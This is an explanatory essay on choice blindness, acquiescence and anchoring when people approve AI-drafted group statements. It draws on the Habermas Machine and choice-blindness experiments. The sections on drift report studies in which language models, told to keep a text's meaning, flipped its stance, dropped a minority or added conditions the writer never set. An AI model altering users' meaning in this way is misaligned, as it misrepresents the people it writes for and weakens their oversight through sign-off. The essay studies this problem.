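# Choice blindness, acquiescence and anchoring when people endorse pre-written statements

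## What participants sign and what could be wrong with it

A group statement is a short text meant to express what a group thinks about a question. Citizens' assemblies, public consultations and online deliberation platforms use these statements to tell a government or company where the group stands. Human facilitators have traditionally written them, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now draft one from written opinions within seconds, leaving the participants to approve it.

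Sign-off is the participants' approval of a group statement before the convener publishes it or passes it on. The convener organises the process and chooses the question, the drafting system and its instructions. Sign-off works as a safeguard only if people object when a draft misrepresents them, and psychologists have found several reasons to doubt that they will. In experiments on choice blindness, people accept as their own a choice or opinion that differs from the one they gave, although researchers dispute whether they fail to notice. Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Anchoring is a tendency for people's judgements to stay close to a starting value or, by extension, a starting draft. Most of the experiments concern individuals judging faces, survey answers or contracts, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to a group approving a shared text.

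Subtle framing is the hardest problem for participants to catch when they sign off on a statement. Wording, emphasis, omission or a dropped condition can shift what the statement conveys without openly contradicting anyone.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an unusually well-documented drafting system that they tested with 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

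Participants work in groups of about five and spend roughly an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person first has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model then generates many candidate statements from these opinions. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as an example. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings and picks the winners before any participant has seen a draft.

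Participants then rate and rank the statements that come out of this simulated election, and their real rankings decide which one wins. Each person writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine uses these critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to produce revised statements, which the group then ranks. Finally, each participant chooses between the initial winner and the revised winner, knowing that an algorithm wrote both.

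Unlike sign-off as most people would picture it, this last step doesn't let participants reject both texts. A participant who finds the same fault in both can give them low ratings, but there is no further revision.

Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, although the mediators were fellow participants with some training and a promised bonus, not professionals. Between 64% and 68% of final choices favoured the revised statement over the initial one. But the developers trained the machine to maximise endorsement, and *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) points out that the validation rests on participants' rankings of the machine's own statements. High endorsement is weaker evidence of fidelity than it looks, because wording alone can raise support and people may knowingly accept a text that fits them imperfectly. Outside raters found no significant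 difference between the machine's and the mediators' statements in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

### A congestion charge, agreed and altered

Suppose a city convenes a panel of 12 residents to discuss charging drivers who enter the centre. Nine would accept a charge once the buses are better. The other three oppose it outright because of what it would cost night-shift workers. The panel agrees on one sentence: "Most of us support a congestion charge, but only if bus services improve first." A drafting system then returns a slightly different version.

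| Version | Wording | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Accompaniment | "Most of us support a congestion charge, together with better bus services." | The buses no longer have to come first. The city can bring in the charge and promise the buses for later. |
| Missing minority | "We support a congestion charge, but only if bus services improve first." | "Most of us" was the only trace of the three opponents, and it has gone. |
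| Reversal | "Most of us oppose a congestion charge, even if bus services improve first." | The statement contradicts nine of the 12 members. |

The accompaniment and the missing minority are subtle framing. Both keep the tone and every topic the panel discussed, but they would lead a council officer to act differently. The reversal is crude, and a panel that let it through could hardly claim to have checked the text.

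The versions also differ in who is well placed to object. The word "first" matters to all nine conditional supporters. Changing "Most of us" to "We" misrepresents only the three opponents, and the other nine will find their own view stated correctly.

### Drift without intent

Language models alter meaning while following ordinary instructions, including instructions to preserve it, so any of these changes can happen even if the convener doesn't want to mislead anyone.

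A language model can shift the stance of a text even when told to keep its meaning. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written texts on 13 contested topics. The researchers asked the models to improve Twitter posts and to turn one-sentence arguments into posts, always keeping the user's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored the stance of each text before and after, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On the Twitter posts, Google's gemma-3-12b-it shifted opinions towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against".

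Some texts ended up on the opposite side of the issue. Among posts about feminism, gpt-5.6-luna, the only proprietary model in the set, turned 18.8% of the posts against it into posts in favour, and 0.92% of the posts in favour into posts against. The figures for gemma-3-12b-it were 60.78% and 0.42%. When the task was to write a post from an argument, which is closer to what a group-statement system does, gpt-5.6-luna flipped 20.82% of the arguments against gun control and 0.55% of those in favour. Rates were far lower on some other topics. For example, the same model flipped 2.32% of the posts against Hillary Clinton. In one published example, a sarcastic post about melting ice with the hashtag #climatechangehoax came back as a sincere call for climate action.

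These rates probably overstate the danger for group statements. Tweets are short and often sarcastic, and one of the three requests was to make the post "more engaging", which invites changes. The classifiers are also only about 82% accurate on feminism and 83% on gun control. Random errors would not produce such lopsided flips, but a classifier that scores polite wording as support could contribute to them. Tsirtsis and colleagues left the flips out of their main analysis, reasoning that a user would be unlikely to share a post contradicting the stance they meant to express. The choice-blindness experiments bear directly on that assumption about what people will sign off on.

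Changes of the accompaniment kind also occur in longer texts. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 student essays from 2021 on self-driving cars, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They asked three models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku) to revise the same first drafts with the same comments, under instructions ranging from general improvement to grammar corrections only. They then converted each essay into a numerical representation of its meaning and measured how far and in which direction revision moved it. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the students' did and in a common direction, while the students' small changes went in varied directions. The models' shift was noticeable even under the "minimal" and "grammar" instructions.

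One grammar edit closely resembles the panel's problem. A student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The model dropped "perhaps" and added a condition the student never set, "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages". Some of the expert comments concerned content, so some changes were requested, but the students changed their essays less when they worked from the same comments.

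Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among those who had the chatbot write much of the text than among those who had no chatbot. People chose how heavily to use it, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the people in each group. The heavy users said that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with the result as everyone else. A participant's satisfaction therefore does not prove that a text represents them faithfully.

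A small change may also be easier to miss when everything around it is new. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one change, such as "some streams" to "all streams", in each of 80 passages and asked four language models whether the meaning had stayed the same. In one condition, the rest of the passage was left as it was. In another, a model had reworded the rest but kept the altered sentence word for word. Rewording raised wrongful approval by 23.3 to 60.0 percentage points, depending on the judge. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 altered passages in the first condition and 60 of 77 in the second. When given a short checklist covering qualifications, frequency and scope, it approved one of 78.

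The judges in that experiment were machines, so the result applies to human readers only by analogy. It applies more directly to conveners who want to replace sign-off with an automated check. Group statements resemble the harder condition because the drafting system writes the whole text from scratch, and no participant has an original sentence to compare it with.

### What happens to minorities

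The evidence is most direct for the missing minority, which researchers have measured in summaries of public deliberation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and judged how well a summary represented it, and how informative, neutral and fit for policy use the summary was. The researchers trained a judging model on these responses and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

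To study minority opinions, they gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, tariff policy and AI's effect on people's lives, and asked each writer whether their view differed from that of most Americans. On a scale from 0 to 1, the summaries represented self-described minority opinions less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A second method, which picked out opinions with statistically unusual content, gave average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Random splits of the same opinions produced gaps of only 0.001 to 0.002.

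The gaps are consistent but small, and the judging model measures them imprecisely. Its scores correlate with human judgements at about 0.48, which is moderate, though well above the roughly 0.20 of the best general-purpose model in the comparison. The two methods also picked out largely different people, with an overlap below 10%. Many self-described minority members had written hesitantly about fairly common views, while the statistically unusual writers often did not know they were unusual. A participant who does not know that her reason is rare has little cause to check whether the summary includes it.

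The Habermas Machine did better on its own test. Minority members made up 29% of the groups on average, and the initial statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, so a round of objections can evidently correct a draft. However, the measure only scores how far each text agrees or disagrees with the question. It would detect the reversed congestion-charge statement, but it might well score "together with" and "but only if" almost the same.

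How a minority fares also depends on the convener's instructions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes a drafting instruction to summarise all participants' opinions while "respecting the decision of the majority". The model counts the opinions on each side and writes a single consensus view. A model that followed such an instruction correctly could still leave the three opponents of the congestion charge out of the headline position. A single line in a prompt can matter a great deal. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited the feature on the social network X that explains posts to readers, and found that its explanations of posts about abortion backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They traced this to one guideline in the published prompt, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically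 significant.

In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues describe other ways the machine itself could be unfair. If the candidate statements leave out a viewpoint, no election can select it. The predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. The voting rule determines how much a minority counts. Participants see none of this, and with a thousand contributors, nobody could easily check whether a statement is based on opinions people actually gave.

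### Four steps in one approval

A panel member may click "approve" for several reasons, but the convener sees only the click. Sign-off stops an altered statement only if a member reads the text closely enough to take in the altered words, notices that they differ from what the panel agreed, and objects, and if the objection then affects the outcome.

Each step can fail separately. A member may skim the statement. She may read "together with better bus services" carefully and still mistake it for what she meant. She may notice the difference but not object, because the meeting has run late or the others seem content. Noticing an error is even harder when the claim is about other people. Participants in the Habermas Machine's main experiments saw group statements but not one another's opinions, so each could check a draft against her own view but couldn't verify a phrase like "most of us".

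The last step lies with the convener, because even a perceptive reader's objection has no effect if it goes into a comment box nobody reads. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on critiques of AI mediation to argue that endorsement is not enough, and that participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how the process represents them.

Two quantities describe how well a panel performs. The catch rate is the share of altered statements to which participants object. For a single member it is the product of the first three steps:

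catch rate = P(reads) × P(notices, having read) × P(objects, having noticed)

Suppose, using invented figures, that each member of a panel of 12 reads the text with probability 0.8, notices the change half the time, and speaks up half the time after noticing. Each member then has a 0.2 chance of objecting (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). If members act independently, the chance of at least one objection is 93% (1 − 0.8¹²). It falls to 49% if only the three opponents can notice the missing minority. If the convener reopens the text only when seven or more members object, the chance of reopening it is below half a per cent, even when all 12 can notice the change. Members who can watch one another decide may not act independently.

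One objection should not always be enough to reject a statement, because members sometimes raise false alarms, disputing the accuracy of a statement that was faithful. (A member who accepts that the text is accurate but dislikes the majority's position has not raised a false alarm.) If each member wrongly disputes a faithful statement 5% of the time, a panel of 12 will raise at least one false alarm for 46% of its faithful statements. A convener who treated every objection as a veto would send those statements back along with the altered ones.

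## The view that people do not notice altered statements

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden, among them Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Thomas Strandberg, argue that people often read an altered statement and sincerely take it for their own view. They propose that people partly construct their opinions when asked, rather than always recalling a finished one, and that the answer in front of them is part of what they use. On this account, someone who finds the opposite of her opinion recorded under her name will often accept it and, if asked, argue for it.

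### Swapped faces

The Lund researchers first reported the effect with photographs. For *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons behind the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants reported only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including every swap they identified afterwards, even doubtful cases, the total was at most 26%. Swaps between dissimilar faces were no easier to catch than swaps between similar ones.

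People who missed a swap usually gave reasons for the choice they had not made. Some of these reasons could only apply to the face they had just been handed, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. This is confabulation, which means sincerely giving reasons for a choice or opinion one did not express. Other participants gave reasons that fit their original choice, and praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

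Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. But these explanations averaged fewer than 40 characters, so any difference would have been hard to detect. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) reports a better test, which collected 391 usable explanations from 80 new participants and encouraged some of them to talk for up to a minute. Word counts and a statistical comparison of meaning still showed very few differences between explanations of real and swapped choices.

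The 2005 participants also overestimated their ability to notice swaps. Before revealing the trick, the experimenters described a hypothetical study with swapped faces. Among the people who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice one in such a study. So a panel's confidence that it would spot a bad draft is poor evidence that it would.

### Reversed answers in a moral survey

In 2006, two psychologists objected that few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, and they proposed moral questions as a harder test (Strandberg, 2020, *The malleability of political attitudes*). Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) ran such a test in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*.

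The researchers recruited 160 people walking through a park to fill in a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. Each person rated 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). For 81 participants, the statements were about general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' personal integrity above their welfare. The other 79 rated statements about issues then prominent in the Swedish media, including government surveillance of email and the sheltering of immigrants due for deportation.

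Participants rated statements printed on a slip of paper, which was lightly glued over part of the first page and designed to blend in. The page beneath carried the same statements with their meaning reversed. When a participant folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed there when she turned the page back. Her ratings were unchanged but now applied to the reversed statements, so a 9 for the statement that surveillance "ought to be forbidden" now appeared as a 9 for the statement that it "ought to be permitted".

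The experimenter then asked the participant to read three statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain her ratings. After each one, the experimenter summed up what the rating implied ("so you do agree that..."), so the participant heard the altered opinion attributed to her before she defended it. The experiment is particularly informative about how people approve pre-written statements because reading aloud all but rules out skimming. A participant who accepted a reversal almost certainly either failed to notice it or noticed and did not object.

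Hall and colleagues counted a reversal as corrected if the participant showed any sign of detecting it after reading the statement, such as changing the rating or saying that she must have misunderstood the question earlier. They also counted suspicions first voiced in the interview afterwards. The experimenter first asked what the participant thought of the questionnaire, then whether anything had seemed odd, and finally demonstrated the trick and asked whether she had suspected anything like it. Anyone who said yes had to point out the altered statements. The researchers excluded ratings of 5, which mean the same after a reversal, and trials on which the trick failed.

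Participants corrected 44.4% of the reversed principles and 50.0% of the reversed current issues. They corrected 33.8% and 48.6% on the spot. In all, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. The accepted reversals had moved answers an average of 4.4 points along the nine-point scale, so these answers were not close to neutral. Even among answers at the ends of the scale, 31.4% of reversals went uncorrected.

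The figures for on-the-spot detection are more relevant to sign-off, because a convener does not normally interview each participant, reveal the alteration and ask whether she had doubts.

### Arguments for the opposite view

Hall and colleagues tested whether participants who accepted a reversal argued for the reversed position, or instead said something neutral or returned to their original view. They transcribed the explanations, removed the experimenters' words and any mention of which way the rating pointed, and asked three raters to judge where each speaker stood. The raters' estimates correlated at 0.71 with the altered ratings, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers. Participants tended to argue more strongly when their altered rating was more extreme. At least once, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough for all three raters to agree.

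Strandberg gives two examples from a later experiment that used a digital survey. One woman had rated her agreement with bringing back a tax on the rich at 93%. When the survey showed 15%, she explained that "just because you earn more money you shouldn't get punished for that", and added that high earners had often studied hard and invested a lot. A man had strongly supported legal downloading of copyrighted material, but the survey showed his rating as 10% instead of 85%. He admitted that this answer was perhaps strange, since he downloaded things all the time. He then reasoned towards it by considering the lost income of people in the entertainment industry, and ended by saying that he felt "very split".

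The second man noticed that the recorded answer conflicted with his own behaviour, but he took the answer as given and tried to explain it. The Lund account predicts this. But fluent arguments alone do not show that a speaker missed the change, because many people can argue either side of a tax debate.

To support the view that people do not notice altered statements, the Lund researchers point to how they ran the interviews. They set no time limit, told participants that they would not judge or dispute anyone's opinions, and used a form on which anybody might mark the wrong box. Correcting an answer should therefore have been easy. Many participants also seemed surprised when they saw the trick. Hall and colleagues add that the final interview question, if anything, encourages people to claim a suspicion they never had, because it gives an excuse to those who have just argued against their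 own opinions. Critics reply that people can notice an alteration and still say nothing.

### How a recorded answer becomes evidence

Strandberg explains these results with self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Bem proposed that people learn about their own attitudes partly the way they learn about other people's, by observing behaviour and inferring the attitude behind it. A participant who clearly remembers her opinion corrects the altered answer because it conflicts with her memory, but if her memory is weak or ambiguous, the recorded answer is the best evidence she has of what she thinks.

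A recorded answer is stronger evidence of what someone thinks when a mistake seems unlikely. Before the 2016 election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, asked people to rate Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on leadership traits, then covertly moved many of the strongest ratings towards the middle. They suggest that participants reason, probably without being aware of it, that they filled in the form themselves, so the answers must either reflect their real views or contain several big mistakes. People who trust themselves to fill in a simple form will prefer the first explanation. Participants corrected 12% of the alterations on paper but 41% in an online version. The two versions differed in several ways, including whether people explained their answers aloud or in writing, but one plausible reason for the gap is that people are more used to websites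 malfunctioning than to marks on paper changing.

This part of the account applies poorly to group statements. A panel member knows that she did not write the draft, so if it fits her badly, she can blame the drafting system and has less reason to conclude that the text must be what she thinks. However, she may have no record of her own to check it against, and if a sentence about "most of us" fits her badly, she can also assume that it describes the others.

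Hall and colleagues argue against the idea that people who defend the opposite view minutes later had no real opinion to begin with. That would mean about half of the Swedish population has no articulated attitude on the most visible moral issues of the day, and it would discredit many surveys on subjects people care about far less. They also don't think the rating scale is to blame, because researchers routinely draw conclusions from differences much smaller than 4.4 points.

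Their reply shows that accepting the sceptic's conclusion would mean giving up a lot, but not that the conclusion is false. A middle position is that a person may value both privacy and security, and the answer in front of her may determine which one she talks about. The difference hardly matters to a convener, because a participant without a settled view has nothing firm to compare a draft with, so her approval is weak evidence that it represents her.

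### An altered political profile

Moral dilemmas may be unusually easy to argue both ways, and most people can't rely on party loyalty to remember where they stand on them. An election is therefore a harder test of whether people miss altered statements. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* during the final stretch of Sweden's 2010 general election, when a left-wing and a right-wing coalition were in a close race.

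Participants first marked their voting intention on a 100-millimetre line running from one coalition to the other. They then rated 12 policies on which the coalitions disagreed, such as petrol taxes, unemployment insurance and nuclear power. For 113 participants, the experimenter watched and secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other side. He hid this sheet, which had glue on it, under his notebook. When the participant handed back the survey, the experimenter placed the notebook on top, and the sheet stuck over the original answers.

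The experimenter altered an average of 6.8 answers per person and asked participants to explain about four of the altered answers each. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 47% of participants corrected none. Those who made corrections said they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Only one person suspected that anyone had tampered with her answers.

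Next, the experimenter laid a colour-coded transparent sheet over the answers and, together with the participant, added up how many favoured each coalition. Of the participants, 92% had made too few corrections to undo the switch, and all of them accepted a total that contradicted their original position. This is less independent evidence than it looks, because the total is simple addition once someone has accepted the individual answers. Hall and colleagues themselves call the result obvious as well as remarkable. It does show how small errors accumulate, since a participant who has let several altered answers pass has little ground for disputing the total.

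Finally, participants marked their voting intention again. On average, it had moved 15.9 millimetres towards the side favoured by the altered score, compared with 1.7 millimetres among 47 people whose answers the experimenter left alone. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% of the participants were willing to consider switching coalitions, but that figure combines quite different groups:

| Voting intention before and after | Share of participants |
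|---|---|
| Switched from one coalition to the other | 10% |
| Went from supporting a coalition to undecided | 19% |
| Went from undecided to supporting a coalition | 6% |
| Undecided both times | 12% |

Only the first group changed sides, and the last did not change category at all. The experiment shows that accepting a false profile can change the voting intention people state a few minutes later. It cannot show how anyone would have voted, because the researchers revealed the trick straight afterwards. About half of the people whose intention did not change cited their ideological identity or their past votes, so a broader loyalty can survive after someone accepts several answers that contradict it.

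The shift in voting intention may also depend on the setting. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment in Argentina, in person and online, and found no change in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*).

### Swapped choices between AI-written texts

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to approving an AI-written draft. Developers pay annotators to choose the better of two AI-written answers, then train chatbots on those choices. The experiment tested whether annotators would notice if someone switched their choices.

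Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of answers to a question or conversation. After some of the choices, Wu showed them a single answer on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice in writing. On four trials per person, this was the answer they had rejected. They could no longer see the original pair, and no label revealed the switch.

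Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 annotators objected to none. In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star, and the annotator chose an answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The justification page instead showed one that called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this answer as specific and accurate.

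A minority of justifications showed such clear confabulation. Wu used language models to classify each justification by its source, then checked the results by hand. Only 21% of the justifications drew on the text on the screen, while 34.5% drew on the answer the annotator had originally chosen and 35.5% were too vague to assign to either. Wu treats the justifications that matched the original choice as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler possibility is that some annotators wrote their reasons from memory and barely looked at the page, since this procedure, unlike the moral survey, did not make anyone read the altered text.

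The 9% also measures how often annotators objected to a swap, which is what matters to a convener, rather than how often they noticed one. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator wrote that this was not the answer she had chosen, so a complaint about the answer's quality did not count. Nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

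The task closely resembled sign-off in some respects. Each annotator sat alone at a screen and saw one fluent AI-written text, presented as something she had already endorsed, with nothing to compare it to. But the texts dealt with unfamiliar subjects, the stakes were low, and she was choosing between two answers by somebody else rather than expressing her own opinion. Many of the preferences were probably also weak, since the annotators agreed with the choices already recorded in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A resident who has spent an evening arguing about a congestion charge has far more to check a draft against.

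How much this matters depends on how many members can object. For example, the draft might leave out the three opponents of the charge. If only they can notice, they act independently, and each objects at the 33.8% rate at which people corrected reversed principles on the spot, there is a 71% chance that at least one will speak up. At Wu's 9% rate, the chance is 25%. If all 12 members can notice the change, the chances rise to 99% and 68%.

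These estimates could be too low, because a panel asked to approve a text knows it should check the wording. Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most participants in the face experiment would have spotted the swaps immediately if their task had been to look for them. The estimates could also be too high, because the moral survey reversed whole positions and Wu replaced whole texts, whereas subtle framing may remove only a condition.

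## The view that people notice but say nothing

The Lund researchers count a swap as missed if the participant never mentions it. Critics reply that participants may notice a swap without reporting it, which researchers call covert detection. For example, a participant may see that the photograph in her hand is the wrong one, assume that she pointed at the wrong card, and give a reason anyway.

Experimenters do not ask participants to watch for errors, because that would give away the purpose of the study. A participant who notices one has to interrupt the task to point it out, and may feel she is accusing the experimenter of a mistake or a trick. In 2006, the psychologists Moore and Haggard raised the possibility that participants notice errors but say nothing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this.

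### Swaps that people identified afterwards

In the first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and guessed which of each pair had scored higher in a photography competition. After 16 of the choices, participants saw a single photograph for five seconds and explained aloud why they had picked it. In eight of these trials, the photograph was the one they had rejected. The researchers used no sleight of hand, and an eye-tracker recorded pupil size.

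Participants reported 185 of the 328 swaps (56.4%) at the time. At the end of the session, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment, and 30 of the 34 people with a recorded answer mentioned the changed choices. The researchers then revealed the manipulation and handed out a sheet showing all 30 pairs. Participants identified 84.5% of the swapped pairs and wrongly marked, on average, fewer than one other pair each. They identified 115 of the 138 swaps that they had shown no sign of noticing at the time.

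Eight people had reported every swap, 23 had reported some and 10 had reported none. The 10 who had reported none did as well on the sheet as everyone else, with an average of 6.7 marks. Grassi and colleagues conclude that up to 80% of the participants had noticed swaps they did not report.

Pupils widen when people are surprised, so the researchers also compared pupil size across trials for the 35 participants with usable recordings. Pupils widened more after a swap than after an ordinary choice, even when the participant did not report the swap. A simple rule based on pupil size correctly classified trials as swapped or ordinary 65.5% of the time, but it did no better than chance at distinguishing reported swaps from unreported ones.

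### Reasons for staying silent

A questionnaire asked people why they had kept quiet and let them give several reasons. Among 13 participants who had reported at least one swap, 11 thought they had pressed the wrong key and seven blamed a fault in the experiment. Of the ten who never spoke up, nine thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

One of these participants responded to the first two swaps with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", but then justified the choice. At the sixth swap, another said the earlier mismatches might have been their own mistake, "but this time I'm very sure". Such delays were common, and the odds that a participant would report a swap nearly doubled with each further swap.

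Of the ten participants who noticed but said nothing, eight said they had come up with reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. They were not confabulating, because people who confabulate believe the reasons they give, and these participants knew the photograph was the wrong one. A fluent explanation of a choice the person did not make is therefore weaker evidence of choice blindness than it seems.

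### The same test with faces

The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as had most of the earlier computer experiments. The 23 participants reported 59.8% of the swaps when they happened, about the same as with the colour photographs. But they marked only 43.5% on the sheet afterwards, including 20 of the 68 (29.4%) they had not reported at the time. They were less likely to report swaps between similarly attractive faces.

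Forgetting explains some of this drop, since participants failed to mark nearly half of the swaps they had reported during the session. If people are as likely to remember a swap they noticed silently as one they reported, and mark an unnoticed swap no more often than an ordinary pair, then participants had noticed roughly half, or slightly less, of the swaps they did not report.

Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that 65.5% of all unreported swaps were covert detections. The estimates were 83% for colour photographs and 29% for faces, so the average is a poor guide to any other material.

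### What the later identifications prove

A participant can mark a pair as swapped on a sheet without having noticed the swap when it happened. By then she knew about the manipulation and could see both photographs side by side. If she remembered explaining why she chose one but now thought the other clearly better, she could infer that the computer had switched them. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge that memory and later inference may affect these answers.

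Answers to the open-ended question are better evidence, because the researchers asked it before revealing anything. The answers show that most people in the first experiment had noticed something wrong at some point, but not how many swaps each person had noticed. With faces, 11 of 20 people mentioned the changes when asked this question. All 22 who answered the later questionnaire said they had noticed, but by then they knew the answer.

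Pupil size does not show what a person understood. In the face experiment, participants' pupils also widened on swaps that they neither reported nor identified afterwards. Either they noticed those swaps and forgot them, or pupils can react to an unexpected picture without the person realising that anything is wrong.

The number of swaps matters too. Johansson and colleagues had warned that a participant who catches one swap becomes suspicious and watches for more, so they also calculated detection rates that excluded trials after a first detection. Over eight swaps in one session, participants have plenty of time to become suspicious. Sign-off is more like the first swap, because a panel may approve only one statement. On the first swap in the photograph experiment, 10 of the 41 participants spoke up and 31 marked the pair later.

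Later questioning has uncovered much less silent noticing with opinions. In the Lund group's moral survey, the interviews raised the share of corrected reversals by only about 11 percentage points for principles and one for current issues. Participants who had just argued against their own view may have been too embarrassed to admit they had noticed, although the Lund researchers expect embarrassment to have the opposite effect. Silent noticing does occur with text, since some of Wu's annotators described the manipulation only afterwards.

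### Trust in the people running the procedure

If people keep quiet because they trust the procedure, they should report more swaps when they have reason to doubt it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the planned methods before seeing the results.

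In their first experiment, 77 students chose between women's faces on a computer, then justified each choice by clicking one of seven buttons. Six buttons each named a feature, such as the eyes, and the seventh read "I chose the other card". The program swapped the chosen face on trials 7, 10 and 14. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error stopped the program after trial 8, and an actor playing a researcher came to fix it. He seemed confident and capable with one group, but admitted to the other that he did not really have the skills for this kind of error.

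| Share of students who reported the swap | Incompetent researcher | Competent researcher | No interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 7 (before the error) | 11% | 15% | 13% |
| Trial 10 | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Trial 14 | 30% | 15% | 29% |

By trial 14, the differences were no longer statistically significant. At trial 10, the competent researcher made no difference compared with no interruption, so Marchant and colleagues infer that participants assume by default that experimenters make no mistakes.

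The other two experiments raised the doubt before the task began. In the second, the actor posed as a fellow participant in the waiting room and either praised or criticized the laboratory to 41 students. Those who heard the criticism reported 25% of the first swaps, compared with none among those who heard praise, but by the third swap the rates were 15% and 14%. In the third experiment, 442 people took part online after reading a welcome message that made the research team seem either experienced or inexperienced. Again, the message affected reporting of the first swap but not the later ones.

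Doubt also made people slightly more likely to object to outcomes that had not been swapped. The false-alarm rate was 2.9% among students who had heard the laboratory criticized and 0.4% among those who had heard it praised. Online, the rates were 3.9% and 2.4%. These increases are small compared with the 25-point difference on the first swap in the waiting-room experiment, so indiscriminate clicking does not explain all the extra reports.

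Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a vague sense of error, and that people speak up only if this sense is strong enough. A weaker sense is enough when the experimenter seems unreliable, because people then find his mistake a more likely explanation than their own. But button clicks cannot show whether participants who distrust the laboratory are more willing to report the mismatches they notice, or look harder and notice more of them.

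A convener who introduces the drafting system as highly accurate may therefore hear fewer objections, whether panel members miss the problems or notice them and say nothing. The effect faded within a few trials, but a panel that signs only one statement has no later trials in which it could fade.

### The Lund group's replies

The most direct evidence against this view comes from an online face experiment with 200 people, reported in Vogel (2024), *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*. Half of the participants knew that swaps would occur and had instructions to catch them. They still missed 24% of the swaps, while the others missed 58%. People who have been asked to point out swaps have no obvious motive for keeping quiet, so at least some failures to notice are real. The difference of 34 percentage points between the groups could reflect silence, inattention or both.

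Vogel also found that, without a warning, the later the first swap came, the less likely people were to report it. Vogel attributes this to trust in what the screen shows, which grows with each ordinary trial. This fits well with the experiments on incompetence, so the two sides agree that trust matters and disagree mainly about how it affects people.

Lund researchers also argue that a wish to please the experimenter cannot explain the results. Vogel cites several studies in which people who scored high on compliance or social desirability were no more likely to miss swaps. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (Remington, White and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 autistic adults, whom the researchers expected to be less susceptible to social demands, with 21 non-autistic adults and found equivalent rates of choice blindness. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate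 difference. More importantly, these findings have little bearing on the reasons people gave Grassi and colleagues, because someone who thinks she pressed the wrong key is not trying to please anybody.

The surprise people show when they learn about the trick is harder to reconcile with this view. In the original face experiment, most of those who had missed every swap were confident that they would notice one, which would be odd to say if they had knowingly played along. None of the participants in the photograph experiment claimed to have been fooled. The difference may lie in the method, because a photograph handed over in person gives no reason to suspect a fault, and a participant may conclude that her memory is wrong. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to experiments with magic tricks, but see no reason why covert detection should occur only at a computer.

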